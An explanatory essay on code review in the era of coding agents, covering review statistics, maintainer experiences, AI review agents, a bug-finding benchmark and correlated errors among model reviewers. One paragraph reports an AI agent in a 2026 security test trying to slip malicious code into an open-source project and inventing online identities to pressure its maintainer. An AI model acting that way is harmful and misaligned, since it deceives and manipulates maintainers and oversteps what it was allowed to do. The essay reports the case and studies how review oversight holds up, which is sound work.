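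Instructions also affect what reviewers find. *Less is More (2022)* describes an experiment in which 150 participants, randomly assigned to four groups, reviewed code. One group received no security instructions, another was told to focus on security, and the other two received security checklists, one of them tailored. Participants told to focus on security were at least eight times as likely to detect the vulnerability as those given no security instructions. The checklists did not improve detection further.

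This supports IBM's view that people have to be prompted to find errors. IBM gave them checklists, but here a one-sentence prompt worked without one. A project could add "Could an attacker misuse this?" to its review page, at least for code that handles passwords or payments. Asking reviewers to look for every kind of problem at once might not work as well, because a reviewer concentrating on security may pay less attention to whether the customer can log in.

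### The arithmetic of a gate

Even a reviewer who misses half of the bad patches improves what a project merges. Suppose 1,000 patches arrive and 200 are bad because they don't fix the problem or they break something else. Reviewers reject half of the bad patches and mistakenly reject a tenth of the good ones. They accept 100 bad patches and 720 good ones, so about 12 percent of the accepted patches are bad, down from 20 percent of those submitted. These inputs are illustrative and don't come from the studies.

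More generally, if a share *p* of the patches is bad, and reviewers refuse a share *s* of the bad ones and *f* of the good ones, then

bad share of accepted patches = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The example has *p* = 0.2, *s* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1. The table changes one input at a time.

| Situation | Bad patches accepted | Good patches accepted | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
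| The example | 100 | 720 | 12% |
| Reviewers refuse 80% of bad patches | 40 | 720 | 5% |
| Reviewers refuse 25% of bad patches | 150 | 720 | 17% |
| 40% of arriving patches are bad | 200 | 540 | 27% |
| Reviewers refuse only 10% of bad patches | 180 | 720 | 20% |

In the last row, reviewers refuse good and bad patches at the same rate, so review has no effect on quality. Counting refusals wouldn't detect this. In the original example, reviewers refuse 180 of the 1,000 patches. If they chose 180 at random instead, the count would be the same, but a fifth of the accepted patches would still be bad.

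A second reviewer helps if the two tend to miss different things. If the second has the same error rates as the first but errs independently, 50 bad patches and 648 good ones get through, and the bad share falls to about 7 percent. If the second instead misses exactly the same bad patches as the first and wrongly refuses another tenth of the good ones, all 100 bad patches get through with only 648 good ones, and the bad share rises to more than 13 percent. Two reviewers who both rely on the author's description may be closer to the second case than the project expects.

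If a project receives 2,000 patches instead of 1,000 and the rates stay the same, the bad share stays at 12 percent, but the project merges 200 bad patches instead of 100. The rates probably won't stay the same, though, because each patch gets half as much attention unless reviewers get more time. This is a concern now that coding agents can write patches faster than people can read them.

None of these studies measured *s* for lightweight review. IBM's two thirds and Aetna's 82 percent came from prepared teams and are shares of errors, not patches. A project can estimate *s* by counting the bad patches its reviewers stopped and the merged patches that later proved bad. In the example, reviewers stop 100 bad patches and accept 100. If only 60 of the accepted ones ever cause a noticeable problem, the project will estimate *s* at 100 out of 160, or about 63 percent, when the true figure is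 50 percent. The estimate improves as the project finds more of the hidden faults.

### Why projects review code that works

Reviewers sometimes reject correct patches. Suppose a volunteer writes a wish-list feature for the online shop, and it passes every test. The company may still reject it because few customers have asked for one and someone would have to maintain it for years. In the formula, this rejection would count toward *f*, as a mistake, unless the project defines a bad patch to include an unwanted one. McIntosh and colleagues cite research showing that open-source projects often reject patches for non-technical reasons.

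Review also spreads knowledge, and a company that judged its reviews only by the bugs they caught would miss most of this benefit. All but one of the employees interviewed at Microsoft mentioned learning as a reason for review. One manager wanted to train "backup developers" for code that only one or two people understood. A developer added the whole team's mailing list as an optional reviewer of a patch so that everyone would hear about the change. Very little of this appears in the review comments, since only 12 of the 570 directed the author to something to read.

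*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) also lists governance and the training of newcomers among the purposes of review. Approval makes a second person partly responsible for the code. If the login page freezes again while the author is on vacation, the team can ask the reviewer, who has at least read the patch. Managers at Microsoft also wanted review to prevent anyone from secretly changing how a product worked.

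For most of these purposes, reviewers depend on the author's cooperation. They ask what a change is for and usually believe the answer, and they read the description to decide where to look. IBM's inspections also relied on cooperation. Fagan insisted that managers never use the results to judge a programmer's performance, presumably because programmers would then have a reason to hide their errors.

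A reviewer may come across an honest mistake because its author doesn't try to conceal it, but a dishonest author can put harmful lines in a long, dull patch, describe the rest accurately and arrange for other people to praise it. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an AI agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the legal news service Out-Law, the maintainer caught the code and refused to approve it.

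## Human review when agents send the patches

The maintainer in that July test reviewed the agent's patch and rejected it. It is less clear how often people review agents' patches in ordinary projects. Published estimates of the share that nobody reviews range from about 14 to 79 percent, depending on which projects and agents the researchers sampled, when the patches arrived, and who counted as a reviewer.

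### Unreviewed patches, from 14 to 79 percent

Many of these studies draw on AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 of these pull requests from projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. About 61 percent had no recorded review from a person or another agent.

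In projects where the researchers had patches from both agents and people, 29 percent of 9,616 agent patches had no recorded review, compared with 35 percent of 5,574 human patches. In the remaining projects, about 74 percent of agent patches had no recorded review. Some of those may come from developers who work alone with an agent and have no colleague to review the patches.

How often agent patches are merged without review depends as much on the mix of agents as on the mix of projects. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) compared merged agent patches from June and July 2025 in two collections, AIDev and MOSAIC-3M. In AIDev, 79 percent had no comment or review from anyone but the author, compared with 49 percent in MOSAIC-3M. OpenAI's Codex wrote 77 percent of the AIDev patches but 11 percent of those in MOSAIC-3M, and it accounted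 for 90 percent of the unreviewed patches in AIDev. Without Codex, the unreviewed share in AIDev would be about 35 percent.

The measured rate of human review also depends on the date. Agarwal and colleagues collected the full pull request histories of projects that use agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent patches had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14 percent, roughly the same as for human patches.

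| Study | Patches | What counted as unreviewed | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | All in the sample | No review by a person or an agent | 61% | – |
| Duma and colleagues | Projects with both kinds | No review by a person or an agent | 29% | 35% |
| Soualhi and Suleiman | Merged, AIDev, June–July 2025 | No comment or review from anyone but the author | 79% | – |
| Soualhi and Suleiman | Merged, MOSAIC-3M, June–July 2025 | No comment or review from anyone but the author | 49% | – |
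| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, mid-2025 | No human review | Over 50% | About 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, early 2026 | No human review | About 14% | About 14% |

The comparison within the same projects is the most useful of these for judging whether people treat agents differently, but it still mixes newcomers with trusted insiders. Soualhi and Suleiman therefore separately examined 2,232 patches from outside contributors, who can't merge their own work. In mid-2025, people other than the author reviewed 82.7 percent of the human patches and 63.6 percent of the agent patches. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the size of the patch, whether it included tests, and the project's popularity.

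### Whose review counts

Suppose a developer at the online shop tells an agent to fix the frozen login page, reads the patch it writes, and merges it. If the agent counts as the author, a person has reviewed its work, but if it counts as a tool, the developer has approved their own patch without independent review.

Whether the developer who invoked an agent counts as an independent reviewer can reverse a study's conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1 percent of agent patches were examined only by that developer, while 21.5 percent of human patches were examined only by their author. Agent patches get more independent review than human ones if the developer counts as independent, and less if not. The fall in unreviewed merges to 14 percent therefore shows that people have started looking at agent patches, but the person looking is often the one who asked for the patch.

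In the projects with both agent and human patches, Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in about 30 percent of agent patches and 31 percent of human ones. But among patches that got any review, people alone reviewed 25 percent of the human ones and 8 percent of the agent ones. About 26 percent of the comments people wrote on agent patches were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6 percent on human patches. A person could write such an instruction after reading the patch carefully or after only seeing that a test had failed.

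Comments can overstate or understate how much human review took place. The researchers counted "lgtm" and "thanks" as human review because they couldn't reliably separate short remarks from real evaluation. A maintainer can also read a patch closely, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a manual review of 717 agent pull requests, all of which had human comments. Of the 364 that were merged, 79 percent showed no sign that a reviewer had prompted a revision or changed the code. In 15 percent, reviewers gave feedback that led to revisions or changed the code themselves. That share was 59 percent for GitHub's Copilot and 0.6 percent for Codex. Developers often use Codex through their own accounts and may ask for corrections before they open the pull request, so the gap between the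 two is not a reliable measure of patch quality.

### More approvals, fewer comments

Habituation means paying less attention to something after many uneventful encounters with it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 11,429 reviews written over about seven months in 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent patches.

The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late period. From the first period to the second, approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. The rest, a majority of reviews, contained only comments. When the researchers instead grouped reviews by how many the person had done before, the approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth to 42.4 percent in the last.

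The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also cut their comments the most. The median wait for a review increased from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because patches spent longer in a queue, though the records can't show how long anyone spent reading.

In the same projects, the approval rate for human patches fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, while the rate for agent patches rose from 30.7 percent in January to 41.7 percent in July, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient toward everyone. The patches had not become shorter either.

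But the agents may have improved, since all four main ones were updated in 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They favor habituation because comments fell as approvals rose, but this is fairly weak evidence, since better patches should also get more approvals and fewer comments.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up on AIDev data, reports that approvals still rise with a reviewer's experience after accounting for the date and the size of the patch. If the agents' general improvement fully explained the rise, the date should matter more than the reviewer's experience. But experienced reviewers may have learned which tasks an agent does well and stopped giving it the others. A better test would be to plant known faults in some patches and check whether reviewers miss more of them as they gain experience.

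Evidence also points to thinner review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied merged patches in open-source projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. By June 2026, patches with traces of AI use received 36 percent as many comments from people per thousand lines of reviewed code as all patches had in early 2024. Patches without such traces received 46 percent as many.

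Over the same period, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183 percent. Multiplying these figures suggests, very roughly, that the number of comments per contributor stayed about the same or rose slightly. Reviewers may be giving as much attention as before but spreading it over far more code.

The share of patches reviewed held up much better than the comments. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of patches without traces of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for patches with traces, but this gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, so a few busy contributors probably caused it. For the 42 accounts with 300 or more patches merged in a single quarter, the share fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

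Agarwal and colleagues found more agent patches getting a review, while Yu and colleagues found reviewers writing less. Both findings can be right, because a project can require a review of every patch without giving reviewers more time.

### Patches that reviewers still refuse

Reviewers still reject agent patches. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 1,059 agent patches with 953 human ones in five projects from January to June 2025. Almost all the agent patches came from Devin, Cognition's coding agent.

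| | Agent patches | Human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the author reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| Someone other than the author approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

In a separate comparison of patches meant to make software faster, other people approved 24 percent of agents' patches and 41 percent of humans' patches. In both comparisons, approved patches were almost always merged, whether an agent or a human wrote them.

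Much of the difference in merges came from people who could skip approval. Human authors merged most of their unapproved patches themselves. If only merges by someone else count, the rates are similar, at 39 percent for agents and 35 percent for people.

A patch can go unmerged even if its code isn't bad. In crewAI, a project for building AI agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that it said duplicated information in a prompt. Nobody approved the patch, and Devin closed it after eight days without activity. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved this patch after seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

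Peralta and colleagues found a similar problem when they read 353 rejected agent patches. Only 36 percent had clearly failed, for example because a test failed or a reviewer said the change didn't work. Another 31 percent were duplicates, abandoned patches or similar cases, and 33 percent had no visible reason for rejection. A project can't use its rejection rate to measure the quality of an agent's code if most rejections have some other cause or no recorded cause.

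Acceptance doesn't establish quality either. Qi and colleagues ran 30 merged agent patches that were supposed to improve performance. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three improved performance by less than claimed, and nine made no significant difference or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on untested inputs, in ways their descriptions didn't mention. The researchers chose patches that were easy to run, so these proportions may not hold for other patches. Reviewers can't confirm a speed improvement just by reading the code, yet they asked for a measurement in only about 3 percent of cases.

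Reviewers say they don't reject patches simply because an AI wrote them. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. The practitioners were willing to review a patch if it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, testing beyond CI, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. The crewAI case suggests that practice may be less even-handed. Still, the survey's conditions are sensible, because without them the reviewer has to do work that the contributor skipped.

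### Thirty patches and 480 minutes

Suppose a project has four reviewers who can each spend two hours a day on review, or 480 minutes in total. If 30 patches arrive each day and one person reviews each, they have 16 minutes per patch. At 300 lines an hour, the slow end of the range in Smart Bear's summary, a reviewer can cover 80 lines in that time.

If the average patch has 120 lines, each takes 24 minutes and the team can review only 20 a day. Ten more patches join the queue every day. The team can keep its pace and let the queue grow, or read faster:

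| Patches arriving each day | What the reviewers do | Minutes per patch | Lines an hour | Waiting after 20 working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Keep their pace | 24 | 300 | 200 |
| 30 | Review every patch | 16 | 450 | 0 |
| 60 | Keep their pace | 24 | 300 | 800 |
| 60 | Review every patch | 8 | 900 | 0 |

When 200 patches are queued, a new one waits ten working days for review. By then other people may have changed the same code, in which case the author has to revise the patch before anyone can merge it. The calculation is also optimistic because it leaves out second readings. If a third of the 30 patches come back once after revision, the team has 40 readings to do and 12 minutes for each.

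Reviewers who read faster clear the queue, but they probably miss more bad patches. At the rates from the earlier example of 1,000 patches, a careful team that receives 30 patches a day merges about 14 good ones and 2 bad ones. A hurried team that clears the queue but refuses only a quarter of the bad patches, instead of half, would merge about 22 good ones and 4.5 bad ones. A company that badly needs the extra seven or eight good patches might accept this trade-off for the color of a button, but would be foolish to accept it for code that handles payments.

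Most projects probably do some of both, like the reviewers Yu and colleagues studied, who took longer to respond and wrote less. A project can avoid the choice only by adding reviewers, making review quicker or reducing the amount of incoming code. In the example, the team could read all 30 patches at its normal pace if each were 80 lines long.

### Apache DataFusion limits its queue

Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for running database queries, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled from June to October. One account opened 12 in less than three hours. Andrew Lamb, a maintainer, describes the project's response in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026).

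Lamb used to believe that anyone who had learned enough about the project to write a patch was owed a review, because the effort showed that they cared. That reasoning no longer worked once most new patches seemed to come from people who had given a coding agent a short prompt and often had not read the result. Lamb thinks most of these people mean well, but a prompt as simple as "find and fix bugs in open source projects" can take up a lot of a maintainer's time.

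The project made several changes:

- Contributors who can't merge code may have only three pull requests open for review at a time.
- Agents must not open pull requests without meaningful human oversight, and maintainers close those that do more quickly.
- A script identifies very prolific authors. Maintainers close their patches if they don't answer comments, or if they answer with unedited text from an agent.
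- Tests now run on the contributor's own GitHub allowance. On some days that fall, jobs on the project's shared allowance had waited more than seven hours to start.

The limit of three makes a contributor choose which patches matter most, but it doesn't cap the total, since a hundred newcomers could have 300 open patches. The total was still rising when Lamb wrote on December 1, so these measures had at best slowed its growth.

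Long queues also affect how maintainers approve patches. Lamb reports that maintainers increasingly seem to approve a patch just because a coding agent has approved it, and that this has made the code worse. He now reviews approved patches before anyone merges them and asks for changes much more often. This second human review takes time from one of the few people who understand the whole system.

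Human review sometimes saves time for everyone who reads the code later. One patch changed more than 1,200 lines, and its effect on the program was hard to verify. After several revisions, the project merged a 191-line version whose effect was clear. At 300 lines an hour, reading that version takes 38 minutes instead of four hours.

Several authors had sent patches that added special cases for particular kinds of nested query. Each patch made its own query work but led to other bugs that produced wrong results, a problem that a reviewer who judged each patch separately could have missed. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and began designing a general solution.

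Lamb notes that people also write patches that solve the wrong problem or treat only a symptom. Agents make such patches much easier to produce, but a reviewer still has to understand the system to recognize them.

### SwiftTerm gets useful patches

Miguel de Icaza has had a better experience with SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old open-source library for building terminal windows, where users type commands. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026), he estimates that about 80 percent of the pull requests he receives involve AI.

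At first, the AI fixes de Icaza found in other people's copies of the project were mostly wrong, because they hid a symptom without fixing the underlying bug. Over the past year, they have become roughly right. Users who would once have sent only a bug report now include a detailed patch. Even if the patch needs work, he values it as evidence that someone had a real problem and as a starting point for fixing it.

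He runs two AI reviews on each patch before reading it line by line. The reviews often find problems that would take him hours to trace. He can then tell the contributor what to fix. If the contributor has disappeared and the bug is critical, he can clean up the patch and merge it himself.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. SwiftTerm's patches mostly come from users who ran into a bug, while many of DataFusion's seem to come from people looking for any project to send patches to. De Icaza doesn't describe a queue of hundreds, and acknowledges that his approach is hard to scale when a few maintainers are already overworked. Both men want a contributor who understands the patch and can discuss it.

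They would probably also agree that a ban on AI is a poor substitute for that. De Icaza sent the game engine Godot a small fix, already tested in real use, and disclosed how he had used AI. Godot rejected it under its AI rules. His team has 60 to 80 other improvements to Godot in its own copy and can keep them there. A project with a strict rule on AI use can thus lose good patches from honest contributors while accepting patches from people who don't disclose their AI use. But Godot has far more patches to review than SwiftTerm, and applying a simple rule takes much less time than judging each contributor.

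### What maintainers report

In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were low-quality or AI-generated (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was almost a third. These figures are impressions, and the category includes good patches written by AI, so they don't measure how many patches waste a reviewer's time.

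Maintainers of large projects worried most about burnout, while those of smaller ones worried most about code quality. About a quarter had no check for AI-assisted code. Six in ten contributors said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it. That figure may be too high, because people who prefer not to read their code may also be less likely to answer a survey about it.

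In the survey, three in four maintainers used AI to help vet contributions, and AI users said it cut their review time by more than 40 percent. In the example with four reviewers, a 40 percent cut would reduce the review time for a 120-line patch from 24 minutes to a little over 14. The team could then review 33 patches a day, enough to keep up if 30 arrive each day but not if 60 do. This assumes that reviewers catch as many faults as before, which the survey didn't test.

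The problem looks much smaller if we count only the patches that maintainers openly call worthless. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests whose titles or labels contained terms such as "slop" or "ai spam". After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects. Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click accounted for 42 percent of them.

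The number of agent-sent patches rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026, then stayed near that level through July. Maintainers rarely merged these patches and typically closed them within three days. Half changed 37 lines or fewer, so many would take only a few minutes to read, though deciding whether the project needs the change may take longer.

The true number is certainly higher, because most maintainers can close a bad patch without labeling it. Some of the increase may also come from the word "slop" becoming popular. The count is most useful for showing how little of these exchanges is recorded. Contributors disclosed their use of AI in only 14 percent of cases, and most maintainers gave no reason for flagging or closing the patch. The reasons maintainers did give ranged from a failed build to the impression that the code looked AI-generated.

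A reviewer's silence is understandable when an explanation would take longer to write than the patch did. But a newcomer who used an agent carefully and made one mistake gets the same treatment as someone who sent 12 patches in an afternoon, and doesn't learn how to do better. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18 percent lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been.

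## Agents that review other agents' patches

A project that receives more patches than its people can review may have another agent do the first review, or the only one. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 pull requests that an identifiable agent wrote and an agent reviewed. These were only 8.8 percent of the agent-written pull requests in their data, but the practice is new. The number of pull requests reviewed this way rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

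### How an agent reviews a patch

A review agent usually starts with the patch, its title and description, and a copy of the project's code. At each step it opens a file, searches the code, looks up an earlier change or runs a command, then uses the result to choose the next step. Finally, it lists its findings, each with a location in the code and an explanation of the problem. Many tools have the agent list the most serious findings first, because a busy author may read only the top of the list.

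Yang and colleagues recorded the steps that ten models took while reviewing patches. Reading and searching files made up 75 percent of the steps, and running code made up only 8 percent. Most agents therefore review much as people do, by reading the code and working out what it would do.

An agent can answer some questions about a patch only by running the code. In a task from yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos from websites, Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code on them. The code found a video's ID on only two of the nine live-stream pages the model tested. Models also differ in how long their reviews last. Half of the reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended by the 17th step, while half of those by Claude Opus 5 ended by the 35th.

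### A benchmark made from confirmed bugs

Researchers need patches with known faults to measure a review agent's recall. Many earlier benchmarks compared an agent's comments with those of the original human reviewers, so an agent could gain points for repeating a trivial remark and lose them for finding a bug those reviewers had missed. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, instead built the benchmark CRBugBench from bugs that people had confirmed by fixing them.

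Half of the benchmark's 1,000 public tasks contain a bug that human reviewers caught. These tasks come from old review discussions in which a comment pointed out a bug and led to a fix before the merge. The agent receives the code as it was when the reviewer commented.

The other 500 tasks contain escaped defects. The researchers found these by working backward from later bug fixes. For each fix, they looked up which earlier patch had last touched each line that the fix changed or deleted, and identified the patch responsible for most of those lines as the source of the bug. This method, known as SZZ, can identify the wrong patch, since the last patch to touch a line may only have renamed something. The researchers therefore had a language model check whether each identified patch had introduced the bug, which reduced 1,168 cases to 736. They then dropped poorly described bugs and sampled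 from the remaining 689. They checked 40 bugs from the finished collection by hand and found that 37 were valid.

Another 800 tasks come from two private codebases at one large company. The codebases average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the public projects.

Nobody tells the agent that the patch contains a bug. Three language models decide by majority vote whether any of the agent's findings matches the known bug. On a sample of 40 reviews, their verdicts agreed closely with the researchers' own. The main score is the share of tasks in which one of the agent's first five findings describes the known bug.

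| Model | Found, of bugs that reviewers had caught | Found, of bugs that reviewers had missed | Average | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | $1.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | $2.97 |

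The best score rose from 47.7 to 71.9 percent between February and July 2026. The gain was largest on bugs that human reviewers had missed, where it is most useful. A review by Claude Opus 5 took about ten minutes. Newer models have come out since, so the best score is probably higher now.

The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 produced about six findings per patch, and the judges looked only for the one known bug, so the rest could be real faults, trivial remarks or mistakes. If only the first finding counts, the model's recall falls to 42 percent.

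GitHub records suggest that patch authors ignore many of the suggestions they get from agents. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, up to November 2025. Authors adopted 16.6 percent of the code suggestions that agents made and 56.5 percent of those that people made. Some of the rejected suggestions were probably correct, because the study also counted a suggestion as rejected if the patch was never merged. Agents have also improved a lot since November 2025. Still, if authors ignore most of an agent's suggestions, they may also ignore the good ones.

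### Where review agents miss bugs

Yang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each property of a patch or bug affects an agent's chance of finding the bug when the other properties stay the same, and they report the results as odds ratios. The odds are the chance of finding a bug divided by the chance of missing it, so a 72 percent chance means odds of about 2.6. The last column below shows the chance that results from applying each ratio to a starting chance of 72 percent.

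| Difference | Effect on the odds | 72% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The patch fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | × 0.52 | 57% |
| The patch is much larger (one standard deviation, on a log scale) | × 0.59 | 60% |
| The patch mixes more kinds of change, such as code, tests and settings | × 0.80 | 67% |
| The bug isn't visible in the changed lines | × 0.38 | 50% |
| The bug concerns usability, not whether a function works | × 0.45 | 54% |

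The first row matters most for bug tracking. Yang and colleagues suspect that an agent reviewing a bug fix focuses on whether the fix is plausible and pays less attention to what else it might break. If so, agents are worst at noticing regressions in bug fixes. The gap may be closing, because Claude Opus 5 outperformed the other models mainly on bug fixes and new features.

Agents also did worse on the private code, by up to 25.5 percentage points. About a fifth of that gap is explained by the fact that only 22.8 percent of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 percent of the public ones. Finding some bugs also required knowledge of the company's products that no model had learned. The public scores may be a little too high, because a model's training data could have included the later fix to a public project.

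Most of the agents' failures came after they had opened the right file. The six strongest models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6 percent of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2 percent, but described the bug correctly in only 56.2 percent.

The reviewing models sometimes assumed that what a patch's author had written was correct. In a patch for Selenium, a browser automation tool, the description and a code comment both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved of it. In a patch for the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 took the faulty line as its example of correct code and checked the rest of the file against it.

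An agent that trusts the description would probably also approve the time-limit patch for the frozen login page.

### Do people and agents miss the same bugs?

Researchers can also use CRBugBench to test whether people and agents tend to miss the same bugs. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.

| | Agent found it | Agent missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers caught it | 398 | 102 | 500 |
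| Reviewers missed it | 321 | 179 | 500 |

Reviewers, the agent, or both caught 821 of the 1,000 bugs, or 82.1 percent. The agent alone found 71.9 percent. If its errors were independent of the reviewers' errors, it would have missed about 140 of the 500 bugs that reviewers missed, and the combined figure would be about 86 percent. It actually missed 179, so the bugs that reviewers miss are also harder than average for the agent to find.

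This dependence is fairly weak, and part of it may come from how the researchers found the bugs. SZZ sometimes identifies the wrong patch as the source of a bug, so the agent reviews a patch that doesn't contain it. If that happened in a tenth of the escaped-defect tasks, the agent's recall on the remaining tasks would be about 71 percent instead of 64, which would remove about half of the difference between the two rows.

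Human reviewers caught 50 percent of the bugs in the table because the researchers chose 500 that reviewers had caught and 500 that they had missed, so the figure doesn't show what share of all bugs people catch. If the researchers had chosen 800 caught bugs and 200 missed ones, the human rate would be 80 percent and the combined rate almost 93 percent. Yang and colleagues mention that their search found about equal numbers of both kinds, but they sampled and filtered the two groups differently. Neither group includes bugs that nobody has noticed.

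In the table, the agent found 64.2 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. This figure measures how much an agent adds after human review, not the share of all bugs it finds.

### Reviewers built on the same model

The patches in CRBugBench go back to 2015, so people presumably wrote most of them. When an agent writes the patch, an additional risk is that a similar agent reviewing it may share the misunderstanding that caused a bug and therefore miss it.

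Most reviews of agents by agents on GitHub carry this risk. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that 208,145 of the 248,641 pull requests they studied had a review from the same product that wrote the patch. For GitHub's Copilot, the share was 95.7 percent. They saw no sign that products automatically approve their own patches. Three of the four products they compared wrote 58 to 65 percent more comments, on average, on their own patches than on other products' patches, although a few patches with very many comments caused most of the difference. But comments don't show which faults the reviewers missed. A product may also run several models, so the model that reviews a patch may not be the one that wrote it.

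Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models improve. Code review differs from answering multiple-choice questions, but if the same pattern holds there, better review agents will miss fewer bugs, and the bugs they miss will overlap more.

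Shared errors limit what a project gains by adding reviewers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where *n* is the number of judges and *r* the correlation:

equivalent independent judges = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

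For ten judges, this gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5 independent judges, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 4.6 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that to five.

Projects should at least start each agent review in a new session, which is an easy way to remove one source of dependence between a patch's writer and its reviewer. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote patches and then rated whether they were correct. When a model saw the patch in a new conversation, it rated a patch that passed the tests above one that failed in about 99 percent of comparisons. When it wrote and rated the patch in the same response, the figure fell to 89 percent, mostly because it rated bad patches too highly. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect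 on its own.

The evidence for using a different model as the reviewer is mixed. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two models solved 116 programming puzzles, and each then reviewed its own solutions and the other's. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to submit a final version, with or without changes.

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken | Correct after review |
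|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's mistakes than Claude did, and it broke many more correct solutions. The reviewer's ability apparently mattered more than whether it was a different model. But ten wrong solutions are too few to measure how often both models miss the same mistakes, and in a real project the tests would catch some of these new errors.

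Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reports a more favorable result. A Claude model produced 30 pieces of code and text, each containing five planted errors. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Song also couldn't verify all the records of the same-model reviews.

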